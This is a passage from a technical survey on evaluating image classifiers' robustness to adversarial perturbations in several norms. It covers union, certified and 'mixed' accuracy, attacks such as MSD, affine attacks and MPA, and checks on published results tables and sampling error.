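For some data, no classifier can be highly robust in every norm. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for the toy problem introduced earlier, which has one strong feature, correct with probability p, and d weak features, each with mean η times the label. For every classifier,

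R_avg ≥ 1/2 for an ℓ∞ budget of 2η and an ℓ1 budget of 2.

Two classifiers show the conflict. One outputs the sign of the strong feature, and the other outputs the sign of the sum of the weak features. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the budgets are 0.06 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ1. The sum of the weak features has mean 300 times the label and standard deviation 100. An ℓ1 attacker can shift it by at most 2, but an ℓ∞ attacker can shift it by up to 10,000 × 0.06 = 600.

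| Classifier | ℓ∞ accuracy | ℓ1 accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Always +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The proof shows that no cleverer combination of the features can do better:

1. The ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label. Inputs with label +1 then have a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. Inputs with label −1 have the reverse.
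2. The ℓ1 attacker flips the strong feature and leaves the weak ones alone. Inputs with label −1 now have a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1, exactly like the inputs with label +1 in step 1.
3. The two attacks thus produce the same two kinds of input, but with opposite labels. Let u be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, and let v be the probability that it answers +1 in the reverse case.
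4. Accuracy is (1 + u − v)/2 under the ℓ∞ attack and (1 + v − u)/2 under the ℓ1 attack. The two always add up to 1.

A stronger attacker can only lower these figures, so the mean is at most 50%. The union can't exceed the mean, so it is at most 50% too. Tramèr and Boneh note that the argument extends to other pairs of norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2.

### How far real networks fall short

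The conflict between norms is total in the theorem but seems much milder on photographs. Tramèr and Boneh measured it by comparing networks trained against both norms with networks trained against one. On CIFAR-10, the best single-norm accuracies were 71.0% in ℓ∞ and 66.2% in ℓ1. If there were no conflict, one network could match both, giving a mean accuracy of 68.6%. Its union accuracy could be as high as 66.2% if every image that failed in ℓ∞ also failed in ℓ1.

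The MAX network reached a mean accuracy of 64.1% and a union accuracy of 61.1%, the latter 5.1 points short of the no-conflict optimum. Most of that shortfall, 3.7 points, comes from lower ℓ1 accuracy (62.5% instead of 66.2%). The other 1.4 points come from images that the network classifies correctly under the ℓ1 attacks but not under the ℓ∞ attacks.

The shortfall was much larger on MNIST, with three norms. The best single-norm networks scored 91.1% in ℓ∞, 78.5% in ℓ1 and 71.8% in ℓ2, so the optimum for the union was 71.8%. The MAX network reached only 52.4%, partly because it had learned to mask its gradients.

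This optimum depends on how well the single-norm networks were trained, so a better training method could beat it. The ℓ1 figures are from 2019, before stronger ℓ1 attacks existed, so the true size of the shortfall is uncertain.

The CIFAR-10 networks trained with MAX and AVG both reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they had enough capacity to fit those images against both attacks. The conflict appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they failed to learn features that resist both attacks. MAX also had a higher mean accuracy than AVG, 64.1% to 62.5%, although AVG trains for the average directly.

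Dai and colleagues argue that one very hard attack can distort both union accuracy and the mean. If even the best network can only guess at random under that attack, every defence will have a union accuracy near or below chance, so union accuracy will hardly distinguish between them. Their competitiveness ratio therefore divides a network's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a reference network trained against that attack. They report the average and lowest ratios.

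With the single-norm networks as references, the ratios for Tramèr and Boneh's MAX network are 92.5% in ℓ∞ and 94.4% in ℓ1, so the network lost slightly more in ℓ∞. Union accuracy doesn't show this difference. But the lowest ratio is a rescaled version of the lowest single-norm accuracy, so it doesn't reflect that attacks in different norms can succeed on different images. If an attack defeats every known defence, a low union accuracy correctly describes the risk, even if it does little to help rank the defences.

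### Certified union accuracy

All the unions so far come from attacks, so they are upper limits. Certified union accuracy is a lower limit. It counts an image only if a verification program proves that no perturbation in any of the listed balls changes the label. For the same network, images and budgets,

certified union ≤ true union ≤ measured union

The images between the two limits are undecided, because no attack has broken them and no proof covers them.

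A common kind of verifier computes a range for each class's score that is guaranteed to contain every value the score can take within the ball. It certifies the image if the bottom of the correct class's range is above the top of every other class's range. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the verifier may fail to certify an image that is safe. Jiang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, which divides difficult cases into smaller ones to get narrower ranges.

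They call their training framework, CURE, the first for certified robustness in several norms, but Croce and Hein (2019) had already used the region-border method described earlier to train networks with proved robustness in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Croce and Hein also found that networks with proved robustness in one norm had no guarantees in the others.

CURE's results show how large that effect can be. During training, CURE computes score ranges for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations and penalises the worse of the two. An additional term makes the two ranges more alike on images that the network already classifies with a guarantee. CURE-Scratch trains a new network this way, and CURE-Finetune briefly retrains one that already has guarantees in ℓ∞. The table gives certified accuracies for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ1.

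| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Certified union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The ℓ2-trained network has the highest mean of the four, 44.1%, but its certified union accuracy is zero. CURE-Finetune has the highest union accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 11.6 points lower than that of the ℓ∞-trained network.

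At smaller budgets (2/255, 0.25 and 0.5), CURE-Scratch's certified union accuracy was 61.2%, barely above the 60.3% from ℓ∞ training alone. The ℓ∞-trained network's union accuracy already equalled its ℓ∞ accuracy at these budgets, so more robustness in the other norms could not have raised its union accuracy.

CURE's certified union accuracy is 70.5% on MNIST, 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 23.5% on TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The paper's abstract misleadingly gives 32.0%, 25.8% and 10.6% as the union robustness, but these are the largest gains, in percentage points, over ℓ∞ training.

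Certified and measured unions from different papers rarely give usable lower and upper limits on union accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Jiang and colleagues report a certified union of 30.4%, while Zhang and Wang measured 18.23% under attack in 2026. The certified figure is higher because its budgets are smaller (2/255, 0.25 and 0.5, against 8/255, 0.5 and 12). To bound a network's true union accuracy, a tester has to run both the attacks and the verifier on that network with the same budgets.

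## Mixed accuracy: four different tests under one name

Researchers use "mixed accuracy" for at least four tests. Each combines norms in a different way, and its result relates differently to union accuracy. The table compares the tests at the same norms and budgets, assuming a perfect search for adversarial examples.

| Test | What happens to one image | Accuracy compared with the union |
|---|---|---|
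| Multi steepest descent (MSD) | One attack chooses a norm at every step and ends inside one ball | Equal |
| Affine attack | Two kinds of perturbation share one budget | Equal or lower |
| Multiple Perturbation Attack | Each pixel value gets its own norm, and every norm keeps its full budget | Equal or lower |
| Random-norm stream | The tester draws one norm, or no attack, at random | Equal or higher |

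Real searches are imperfect, so measured figures can break these relations.

### MSD: one attack that chooses the norm at every step

Maini and colleagues designed MSD as a version of PGD that takes all the budgets into account at once. It starts with a perturbation δ of zero and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbed image.
2. For each norm, take that norm's steepest step from δ and project the result into that norm's ball. With three norms, this gives three candidates.
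3. Compute the loss for each candidate, and keep the one with the highest loss as the new δ.

In symbols, where v_p is the steepest step in norm p and Π_p is the projection into its ball:

δ_p(t+1) = Π_p[ δ(t) + v_p(δ(t)) ] for each norm p

δ(t+1) = whichever δ_p(t+1) gives the highest loss

The final perturbation lies inside the ball of the last norm chosen. Clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 keeps it there, because clipping can only shrink the change to each pixel. MSD therefore searches the same set of perturbations as separate ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Any image that it breaks is a union failure, so accuracy under MSD is an upper limit on true union accuracy.

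Maini and colleagues argue that MSD could be stronger than separate PGD attacks, each of which is confined to one norm's ball. But once the perturbation has grown, switching norms erases most of the earlier progress. Suppose that δ changes twelve values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 1 each, which uses the whole ℓ1 budget of 12. Switching to an ℓ∞ candidate with a budget of 0.03 cuts each of those changes to 0.03. Conversely, projecting a change of 0.03 to all 3,072 values into the ℓ1 ball leaves only about 0.004 per value. MSD may therefore stay with a norm that looked best in the first few steps, whereas separate PGD attacks follow every norm to the end.

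MSD has been more successful in training than in testing. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues tried many training settings for each method. About 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50% accuracy in the worst case over four attacks, while only 10% of the MAX runs exceeded 40% accuracy. With MSD, they could also correct a bias towards one norm by changing the relative step sizes, but this did not help with MAX or AVG. In 2026 Zhang and Wang still generated their training attacks with MSD, but they measured the resulting networks' accuracy in each norm with AutoAttack.

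### Why MSD and union columns disagree

Wang and colleagues, who developed robust mode connectivity (RMC), report both figures for CIFAR-10. Their union column combines three PGD attacks image by image, with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

| Network and training norms | Lower of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | ℓ1 | PGD union | MSD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 29.66% | 16.61% | 21.85% | 15.27% |
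| MSD, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 45.92% | 35.64% | 34.37% | 45.72% |
| RMC, full procedure, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | 48.89% | 38.83% | 36.86% | 47.18% |
| MSD, all three | 40.14% | 47.50% | 38.35% | 38.20% |
| RMC, full procedure, all three | 46.21% | 46.23% | 41.47% | 44.75% |
| RMC, faster variant, all three | 46.10% | 46.39% | 42.03% | 45.07% |

The MSD figure is 6.58 points below the union figure in the first row and 11.35 points above it in the second. Either can be higher, even when both tests cover the same norms, because each search can miss images that the other breaks. Both figures are upper bounds on the true union accuracy, which is unknown.

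The second row probably has a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues don't state which norms each MSD attack covered, but the figures suggest that the attack on the networks trained in two norms used only ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The MSD accuracy of those networks is within two points of the lower of their ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies, and eight to ten points above their ℓ1 accuracy. An MSD attack that included ℓ1 would have had to miss many images that plain ℓ1 PGD breaks. Wang and colleagues also compare these networks with each other only on ℓ∞ and ℓ2, because the networks' training did not include ℓ1.

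If so, 45.72% is an upper limit on accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, and a very loose one on the three-norm union. The 34.37% in the union column includes ℓ1 failures, so it isn't a limit on the two-norm accuracy.

In the first row, the PGD union is printed as 21.85%, but a union can't exceed the accuracy in any of its norms, and the network's ℓ1 accuracy is only 16.61%. The 21.85% must come from different attacks, different images or a mistake. The MSD figure of 15.27% is below the ℓ1 accuracy and far below the ℓ2 accuracy, so this MSD attack almost certainly did include ℓ1. But the correct PGD union might be above or below 15.27%, so we can't tell from this row whether MSD was the stronger test.

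The last three rows give the fairest comparison, assuming MSD covered all three norms there. The two tests give nearly the same accuracy on the MSD-trained network. On the two RMC networks, accuracy was about three points higher under MSD than under the separate attacks. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2022) also found in *Multiple Perturbation Attack* that MSD does little to reduce the accuracy of a finished network, although they give no figures.

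The two-norm RMC network has the highest MSD accuracy of the six networks, 47.18%, but its union accuracy is about five points lower than that of the faster three-norm variant. MSD accuracy therefore can't replace union accuracy. A tester can, however, add MSD to the other attacks and count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them.

### Affine attacks: two perturbations share one budget

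Tramèr and Boneh asked whether a network that withstands each kind of perturbation also withstands a combination of two. For two sets of perturbations S1 and S2, their affine attacker may use any sum

r1 + r2, with r1 in β·S1 and r2 in (1 − β)·S2, for any β from 0 to 1.

For a norm ball, β·S is the ball with its budget multiplied by β. For instance, if the full budgets are 12 for ℓ1 and 0.03 for ℓ∞, an attacker with β = 0.5 can combine an ℓ1 perturbation of size 6 with an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.015. Setting β to 1 or 0 gives the two original attacks, so the affine set contains the whole union. For two norm balls, the affine set is their convex hull, discussed earlier under budgets.

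Tramèr and Boneh proved that affine attacks on a linear classifier achieve no more than the union of the two ℓp balls. To see why, take the earlier example of a classifier whose score is a sum of pixel values, this time 200 of them, and ignore the limits on those values:

1. The ℓ1 attacker can shift the score by 12.
2. The ℓ∞ attacker can shift it by 200 × 0.03 = 6.
3. With β = 0.5, the affine attacker can shift it by 6 + 3 = 9.

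For any β, the affine shift is a weighted average of 12 and 6, so it can't exceed 12. The same argument works for any weights on the pixels, and for a neural network that is linear inside both balls around an image.

More strongly non-linear networks have no such protection. Tramèr and Boneh describe a version of their toy problem in which a non-linear classifier can resist both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, but no classifier can resist the affine attacks.

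Affine attacks are stronger when one of the perturbations is a rotation or a shift of the image. In the toy problem, a rotation or shift moves the strong feature to one of N positions, and a fraction β of its budget allows a fraction β of those positions. If the most damaging position is among the first half, the attacker can give up the other half without weakening the attack, and can also use half the ℓ∞ budget. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in this problem the combination is strictly stronger than the union, even against a linear classifier, as long as the classifier gives the strong feature the most weight and all weights are positive.

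They tested affine attacks on networks they had trained with MAX. To combine ℓ∞ and ℓ1, their attack updated the two perturbations in turn. To combine ℓ∞ with rotation, it drew random shifts of up to 3β pixels and rotations of up to 30β degrees, ran an ℓ∞ attack with the remaining budget on each result, and kept the worst one.

| Dataset and perturbations | Union accuracy | Accuracy under affine attack | Fall |
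|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 points |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 points |

They left out combinations of norms on MNIST because that network masks its gradients.

Tramèr and Boneh conclude from the first row that affine combinations of norms are no stronger than the union. This is slightly too strong, because accuracy fell by 31 images out of 1,000. Some of the successful perturbations may lie outside both balls, which would mean that the network isn't quite linear near those images. Others may lie inside one ball, where the original attacks should have found them, and then the union accuracy of 61.1% was too high. Measuring the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ size of each successful perturbation would show which explanation applies to it. The falls for rotation are much larger and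 agree with the theory, so union accuracy that includes rotations overstates robustness to an attacker who can combine them with pixel noise.

### Multiple Perturbation Attack: a norm for each pixel value

MSD chooses one norm for the whole image at each step. Tran and colleagues let their Multiple Perturbation Attack (MPA) choose separately for each pixel value, on the theory that different pixels are vulnerable to different kinds of change. Each of its 20 iterations works as follows:

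1. Compute the gradient and the steepest steps in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.
2. Give every pixel value three weights, one per norm, and adjust the weights for 17 rounds to raise the loss of the blended step.
3. For each pixel value, apply only the step with the largest weight. This divides the values into three groups.
4. Project each group into its own norm's ball, with that norm's full budget.
5. Stop if the network now gives a wrong label. Otherwise, keep the weights as the starting point for the next iteration.

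The attack doesn't divide the budgets among the groups, so its perturbation can leave all three balls. On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues used budgets of 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.03 in ℓ∞. Suppose that the ℓ1 group contains twelve values that change from 0 to 1, and the ℓ∞ group contains the other 3,060 values, which change by 0.03 each. Both groups are within their budgets, but the whole perturbation isn't within any of them:

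| Norm | Size of the whole perturbation | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 12 + 3,060 × 0.03 = 103.8 | 12 |
| ℓ2 | √(12 + 3,060 × 0.0009) = 3.84 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.03 |

MPA can also be stronger than the union attack on a linear classifier, which an affine combination of norms can't be. If the classifier's score is the sum of 200 pixel values, MPA can change 12 of them by 1 and the other 188 by 0.03, which shifts the score by 17.64. The union and affine attackers can shift it by at most 12. If the label changes only after a shift of 15, the classifier is correct under the union attack but fails under MPA.

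A published union accuracy can therefore be correct even if the same network's MPA accuracy is lower. Tran and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with MSD that scored 44.1% under ℓ∞ AutoAttack, its lowest single-norm result, and 26.0% under MPA. The network may have failed on perturbations that no single-norm test allows.

MPA can also miss failures inside the balls. In principle, it could produce any ℓ1 perturbation by assigning every pixel value to the ℓ1 group. But one ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had 10.7% accuracy under ℓ1 AutoAttack and 20.7% under MPA, so for at least 10% of the test images, MPA missed an allowed perturbation that causes an error.

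For ImageNet, Tran and colleagues halved the budgets and attacked 5,000 images. They give no union column, so the table below adds the range in which the AutoAttack union accuracy must lie, calculated from the clean and single-norm accuracies using the bounds in the previous section. The networks are all from RobustBench and are labelled by first author.

| Network | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Possible union | MPA |
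|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti | 79.98% | 71.32% | 77.38% | 55.40% | 44.14% to 55.40% | 53.46% |
| Salman | 74.82% | 50.64% | 69.66% | 46.96% | 17.62% to 46.96% | 39.36% |
| Engstrom | 69.96% | 44.36% | 65.00% | 37.90% | 7.34% to 37.90% | 31.70% |

MPA beat the strongest single-norm attack on all three networks, by 1.94, 7.60 and 6.20 points. But all three MPA figures are within the possible range for the union, so running AutoAttack in each norm and combining the results image by image might have been the stronger test. These figures also aren't comparable with most published ImageNet unions, because the halved ℓ1 budget is only 6, while Croce and Hein allowed 255 on ImageNet.

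Tran and colleagues defend the larger set of perturbations by arguing that people can hardly see the changes. On the MSD-trained CIFAR-10 network, MPA's successful images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.4, compared with 30.8 for ℓ∞ AutoAttack and 40.9 for ℓ2 AutoAttack. A higher ratio means the image is closer to the original. A ratio of 32.4 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 1.3, more than twice the ℓ2 budget. Their argument is a reasonable one for studying a new threat model, but it doesn't make the results comparable with those for a union of norm balls.

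### Random-norm streams: one draw for each image

A tester can also mix norms across the test set by drawing a condition at random for each image, such as "no attack", "ℓ1" or "ℓ∞", and recording whether the network is right under that condition. Every perturbation stays inside one ball, and the norm no longer depends on what would fool the network.

An image's chance of counting as correct is the total probability of the conditions that it passes. Averaging these chances over all images gives

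expected accuracy = w0 × C + w1 × a1 + … + wn × an

where C is clean accuracy, w0 is the share of unattacked images, and each norm i has accuracy ai and share wi. This is the weighted mean from the previous section with clean images added.

The table applies the formula to two CIFAR-10 networks from Tramèr and Boneh. The first stream is half clean, with a quarter of the images under ℓ∞ attack and a quarter under ℓ1. The second is 80% clean, with 10% under each attack.

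| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union | Half-clean stream | 80% clean stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 82.3% |
| MAX | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% | 77.7% | 85.8% |

For the ℓ∞-trained network, the half-clean figure is 0.5 × 92.0 + 0.25 × 71.0 + 0.25 × 16.4 = 67.85. The networks differ by 44.7 points in union accuracy, but by 9.8 on the first stream and only 3.4 on the second. A reader could not tell from "82.3% mixed accuracy" that ℓ1 attacks break most images.

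With the same attacks and images, a stream's accuracy can't be lower than the union accuracy, because an image the network classifies correctly under every attack is also classified correctly under whichever one the tester draws. But the random draw adds noise. Redrawing the conditions for the same 1,000 images would typically move the ℓ∞-trained network's half-clean figure by about 1.2 points. A tester who has already run every attack on every image can avoid this noise by computing the weighted mean directly.

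Some papers report such a mean without describing it as a stream. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) has an "Avg" column that gives the mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, which is equivalent to accuracy on a half-clean stream.

*MixDefense* (2021) uses equal numbers of clean and attacked images to test a detector of attacked images rather than a classifier. A detector that labels every image clean would score 50%, however accurate the classifier is. For the classifier and detector together, *MixDefense* counts an attacked image as a success if the detector flags it or the classifier labels it correctly. Neither figure should be listed in a column of ordinary classification accuracies.

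The formula also assumes that the mix doesn't affect the classifier. *DAD++* (2023), which describes a test-time defence, gives results for streams with twice as many attacked images as clean ones and for the reverse. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2% when most images were attacked, and by 3 to 7% when most were clean. For a defence like this, results from one mix can't predict accuracy on another.

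#### Does the classifier know the norm?

Some defences process clean and attacked images differently, so the test must not reveal which kind an image is. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, treat clean, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ images as four domains with different statistics. Their network normalises each image once for each domain, and a small sub-network estimates how much weight to give each version. They note that some earlier work selected the processing by hand, which requires knowing in advance whether an image is adversarial. Accuracy measured with that knowledge would overstate the defence's accuracy on any real stream of images.

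Tramèr and Boneh give an example of how a system could do well on such a stream. The rotations in their CIFAR-10 tests leave black pixels at the edges, so a system could send images with black edges to a network trained on rotations and all others to an ℓ∞-trained network. From their figures, this pair would average about 76.8% over the two kinds of attack, compared with 73.0% for a single network trained on both. But an affine attacker could probably defeat the pair by adding a slight rotation to an ℓ∞ perturbation. The system would then send the image to the rotation-trained network, which scored 0.0% under ℓ∞ attacks. Zhang and Wang raise the same concern about networks that route images between specialised parts, since an attacker may steer an image to the part that handles it worst.

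The word "mixed" also appears in the names of training methods. In *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019) tested two kinds of "mixed adversarial training" on CIFAR-10. One trains on an attack in a randomly chosen norm for each image, and the other trains on the more damaging of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Under PGD attacks, the random version scored 40% in ℓ∞ and 55% in ℓ2, while the other scored 37% and 50%. Both scored 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful ℓ2 change. On a stream split evenly between the two norms, the random version would score 47.5% with PGD as the ℓ2 attack and 20% with Carlini–Wagner. The choice of attack for each norm can therefore matter as much as each norm's share of the stream.

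### What to state with a mixed figure

A paper that prints a mixed accuracy should replace the word "mixed" in the column heading with the name of the test, such as "MSD over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞" or "50% clean, 25% ℓ∞, 25% ℓ1". It should also give:

- **Norms and budgets for every row.** If the norms in the attack differ between networks, as they seem to in Wang and colleagues' table, the rows need separate columns.
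- **How the norms combine.** The reader needs to know whether each perturbation stays inside one ball, shares a budget between two, or uses several full budgets. For the last two, the paper should report the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of the successful perturbations.
- **Search settings.** These include the number of steps and restarts, and the step size in each norm, because the relative step sizes influence which norm MSD chooses.
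- **The ordinary union on the same images.** A mixed attack that stays inside the balls can join the union's list of attacks. One that can leave them needs its own column.
- **For a stream, the share and accuracy of each condition.** Readers can then recompute the figure for other shares. The paper should also say whether the tester drew conditions at random or computed the mean, which attack represented each norm, and whether the classifier had any information about the condition.

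## Checking a results table for errors and missing information

A reader can find some errors in a results table with simple arithmetic, but can find others only by comparing the table with the text. It therefore helps to start with what each column means.

### Read the definitions

*Generalist++* (Wang and colleagues, October 2025) defines "union" as the average of a network's AutoAttack accuracies in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. This is a mean over norms, and it can rank two networks in the opposite order from their true union accuracies. The table shows two of the paper's CIFAR-10 baselines, both WRN-32-10 networks. The last column gives the range that the true union over the two norms must lie in, calculated with the bounds explained earlier.

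| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ (8/255) | ℓ2 (128/255) | Printed "union" | Possible union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 86.27% | 46.65% | 67.12% | 56.89% | 27.50% to 46.65% |
| TRADES | 87.20% | 49.81% | 56.70% | 53.26% | 19.31% to 49.81% |

MSD leads TRADES by 3.63 points in the printed column because of its high ℓ2 accuracy, but its lowest single-norm accuracy is 3.16 points below that of TRADES. Neither network's union accuracy can be as high as the printed figure. The ranges of possible union accuracies overlap, so the table doesn't show which network's is higher. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 results, union accuracy was at most 1.4 points below the lowest single-norm accuracy. If the same were true here, TRADES would have a union accuracy of at least 48.4%, which is more than MSD can reach. It is therefore reasonable to guess that TRADES has the higher union accuracy, but only the results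 for each image could confirm this.

The definition matters even more when a reader compares papers. The highest "union" for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in *Generalist++* is 47.42%, while Jiang and Singh's best ImageNet union is 29.1%. But the *Generalist++* network's true union can be at most 35.86%, because that is its ℓ∞ accuracy. It was also tested with an ℓ2 budget of 64/255, about an eighth of Jiang and Singh's, and without an ℓ1 attack.

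Row labels can also be wrong. The *Generalist++* tables have a row labelled "RMC" with the reference number that the text gives for RAMP, so the row probably shows RAMP, Jiang and Singh's method, not robust mode connectivity.

### Test the arithmetic

In any table that counts clean mistakes as failures under attack, robust accuracy can be at most the clean accuracy, and union accuracy can be at most the lowest single-norm accuracy. *S2O* states the union rule explicitly, and its union figures are consistent with it. Both rules also hold for averages over several training runs, as long as every column averages the same runs.

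The results for the ℓ∞-trained network in the earlier comparison of MSD and union figures break the second rule, because the union accuracy (21.85%) is higher than the ℓ1 accuracy (16.61%). The row appears in the 2023 paper on robust mode connectivity by Wang and colleagues and again in the 2024 paper by Wang, Li and Hero. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, so readers shouldn't reuse the union figure. The papers' main comparison still holds, because even 21.85% is far below the 38.35% they report for MSD trained on all three norms.

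Readers can check a column of averages by recalculating it. For one CIFAR-100 network, *Generalist++* reports accuracies of 24.23% in ℓ∞ and 38.25% in ℓ2, with an average of 33.84%. The correct average is 31.24%. The network still ranks first among the ResNet-18 models, but its lead over the best baseline shrinks from 4.86 points to 2.26.

The number of test images also limits which accuracies are possible. With 5,000 images, each image counts for 0.02 percentage points, so every accuracy must be a multiple of 0.02. All the clean and attacked accuracies in the ImageNet table of *Generalist++* are multiples of 0.02, which is consistent with the 5,000 images that Wang and colleagues describe. This also suggests that each figure comes from a single training run, since averages over several runs would often fall between the multiples.

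Some figures look odd without breaking any rule. In *Generalist++*, the CIFAR-100 row for interpolated adversarial training shows an ℓ2 accuracy of 55.76% under PGD and 28.73% under AutoAttack. No other ResNet-18 in the table loses more than 5 points between these two attacks. Gradient masking or a misprint could explain the gap, and running the attacks again would show which.

### Match the attacks, images and networks

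The second rule applies only if the union and single-norm accuracies come from the same attacks on the same images. Wang, Li and Hero calculate their union from PGD attacks but also report AutoAttack accuracies. Their method, efficient robust mode connectivity (ERMC), finds a curve of robust networks. ERMC-3 and ERMC-5 average the outputs of three and five networks from that curve.

| Method | Union under PGD | Lowest AutoAttack accuracy | Lower of the two |
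|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 38.35% | 37.87% | 37.87% |
| E-AT | 41.08% | 41.41% | 41.08% |
| ERMC-1 | 41.94% | 43.97% | 41.94% |
| ERMC-3 | 45.27% | 42.88% | 42.88% |
| ERMC-5 | 51.41% | 49.33% | 49.33% |

For MSD, ERMC-3 and ERMC-5, the union accuracy, measured with PGD, is higher than the AutoAttack accuracy in a single norm. This isn't an error, because AutoAttack is stronger than PGD. AutoAttack succeeded on more images in one norm than PGD did in all three, so the printed union accuracy is too high. If both tests used the same images, the AutoAttack accuracy in the last column is a better upper limit on the true union accuracy. ERMC-3 leads ERMC-1 by 3.33 points in the union column but by only 0.94 in the last one.

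All the figures in a claim should also describe the same network. Wang, Li and Hero report that ERMC loses 2.34 points of clean accuracy compared with the ℓ∞-trained network, and call this more modest than the losses of MSD and E-AT. But the 2.34 figure is for ERMC-1. ERMC-5, which has the largest gains in robustness, loses 5.59 points, more than MSD's 3.65, and has to run five networks for every image.

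Baseline results also need checking. Jiang and Singh copied the baseline results in one of their tables from Croce and Hein. This saves a lot of computation, but readers then have to check that both papers used the same test images and attack settings. Retraining the baselines avoids this problem but can produce weak versions of them. In *Generalist++*, a ResNet-18 trained with E-AT scores 72.68% on clean images and 34.98% under ℓ∞ attacks. The figures that Jiang and Singh copied for E-AT on a similar network are 82.2% and 42.7%. The retrained baseline is 8 to 10 points below these published results, which makes a new method look better than it should in comparison.

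### Work out the sampling error

A test set is a sample of all the images that a classifier might meet, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. At 47% accuracy, the margins are:

| Test images | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
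| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a paper on testing language models, recommends printing the standard error in parentheses below each score, and the same format works here. It also criticises the use of the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the mean score and n is the number of images, for scores that can be fractions. The mean over norms is such a score because it gives images partial credit, so the formula would overstate its standard error. The correct standard error is the standard deviation of the images' individual scores divided by √n.

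In its ImageNet table, *Generalist++* bolds 35.88% as the best ℓ∞ AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet-50. Another version of the method has 35.86%, a difference of one image out of 5,000.

### Compare two models on the same images

Suppose that model A classifies 47% of 1,000 images correctly under attack and model B classifies 45% correctly. If they had been tested on different images, the 95% margin for the difference would be about 4.4 points, and the lead of 2 points would mean little. But both models faced the same images, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The variance of the difference is

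Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

so the more the models agree, the smaller the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison in general, because it gives a more sensitive test without any new data.

Only the images on which the models disagree affect the comparison. Let b be the number that only A classifies correctly and c the number that only B does. A's lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

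√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The table gives two cases that fit the same accuracies.

| Only A correct | Only B correct | A's lead | 95% margin | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 15 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points | 0.007 |
| 110 | 90 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 0.18 |

In the first case A is almost certainly better on images of this kind, but in the second the lead could easily be chance. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which asks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. Its statistic is

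χ² = ( |b − c| − 1 )² / (b + c)

with one degree of freedom. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) cites Dietterich's 1998 finding that this test is preferable to one that compares the two proportions as if they were independent. The formula is an approximation for larger counts. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) switches to an exact binomial calculation when the models disagree on fewer than 25 test items.

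A reader can't do any of this with the two accuracies alone, because 47% and 45% are compatible with anything from 20 to 920 disagreements. The same calculation works for union accuracy if "correct in every norm" replaces "correct".

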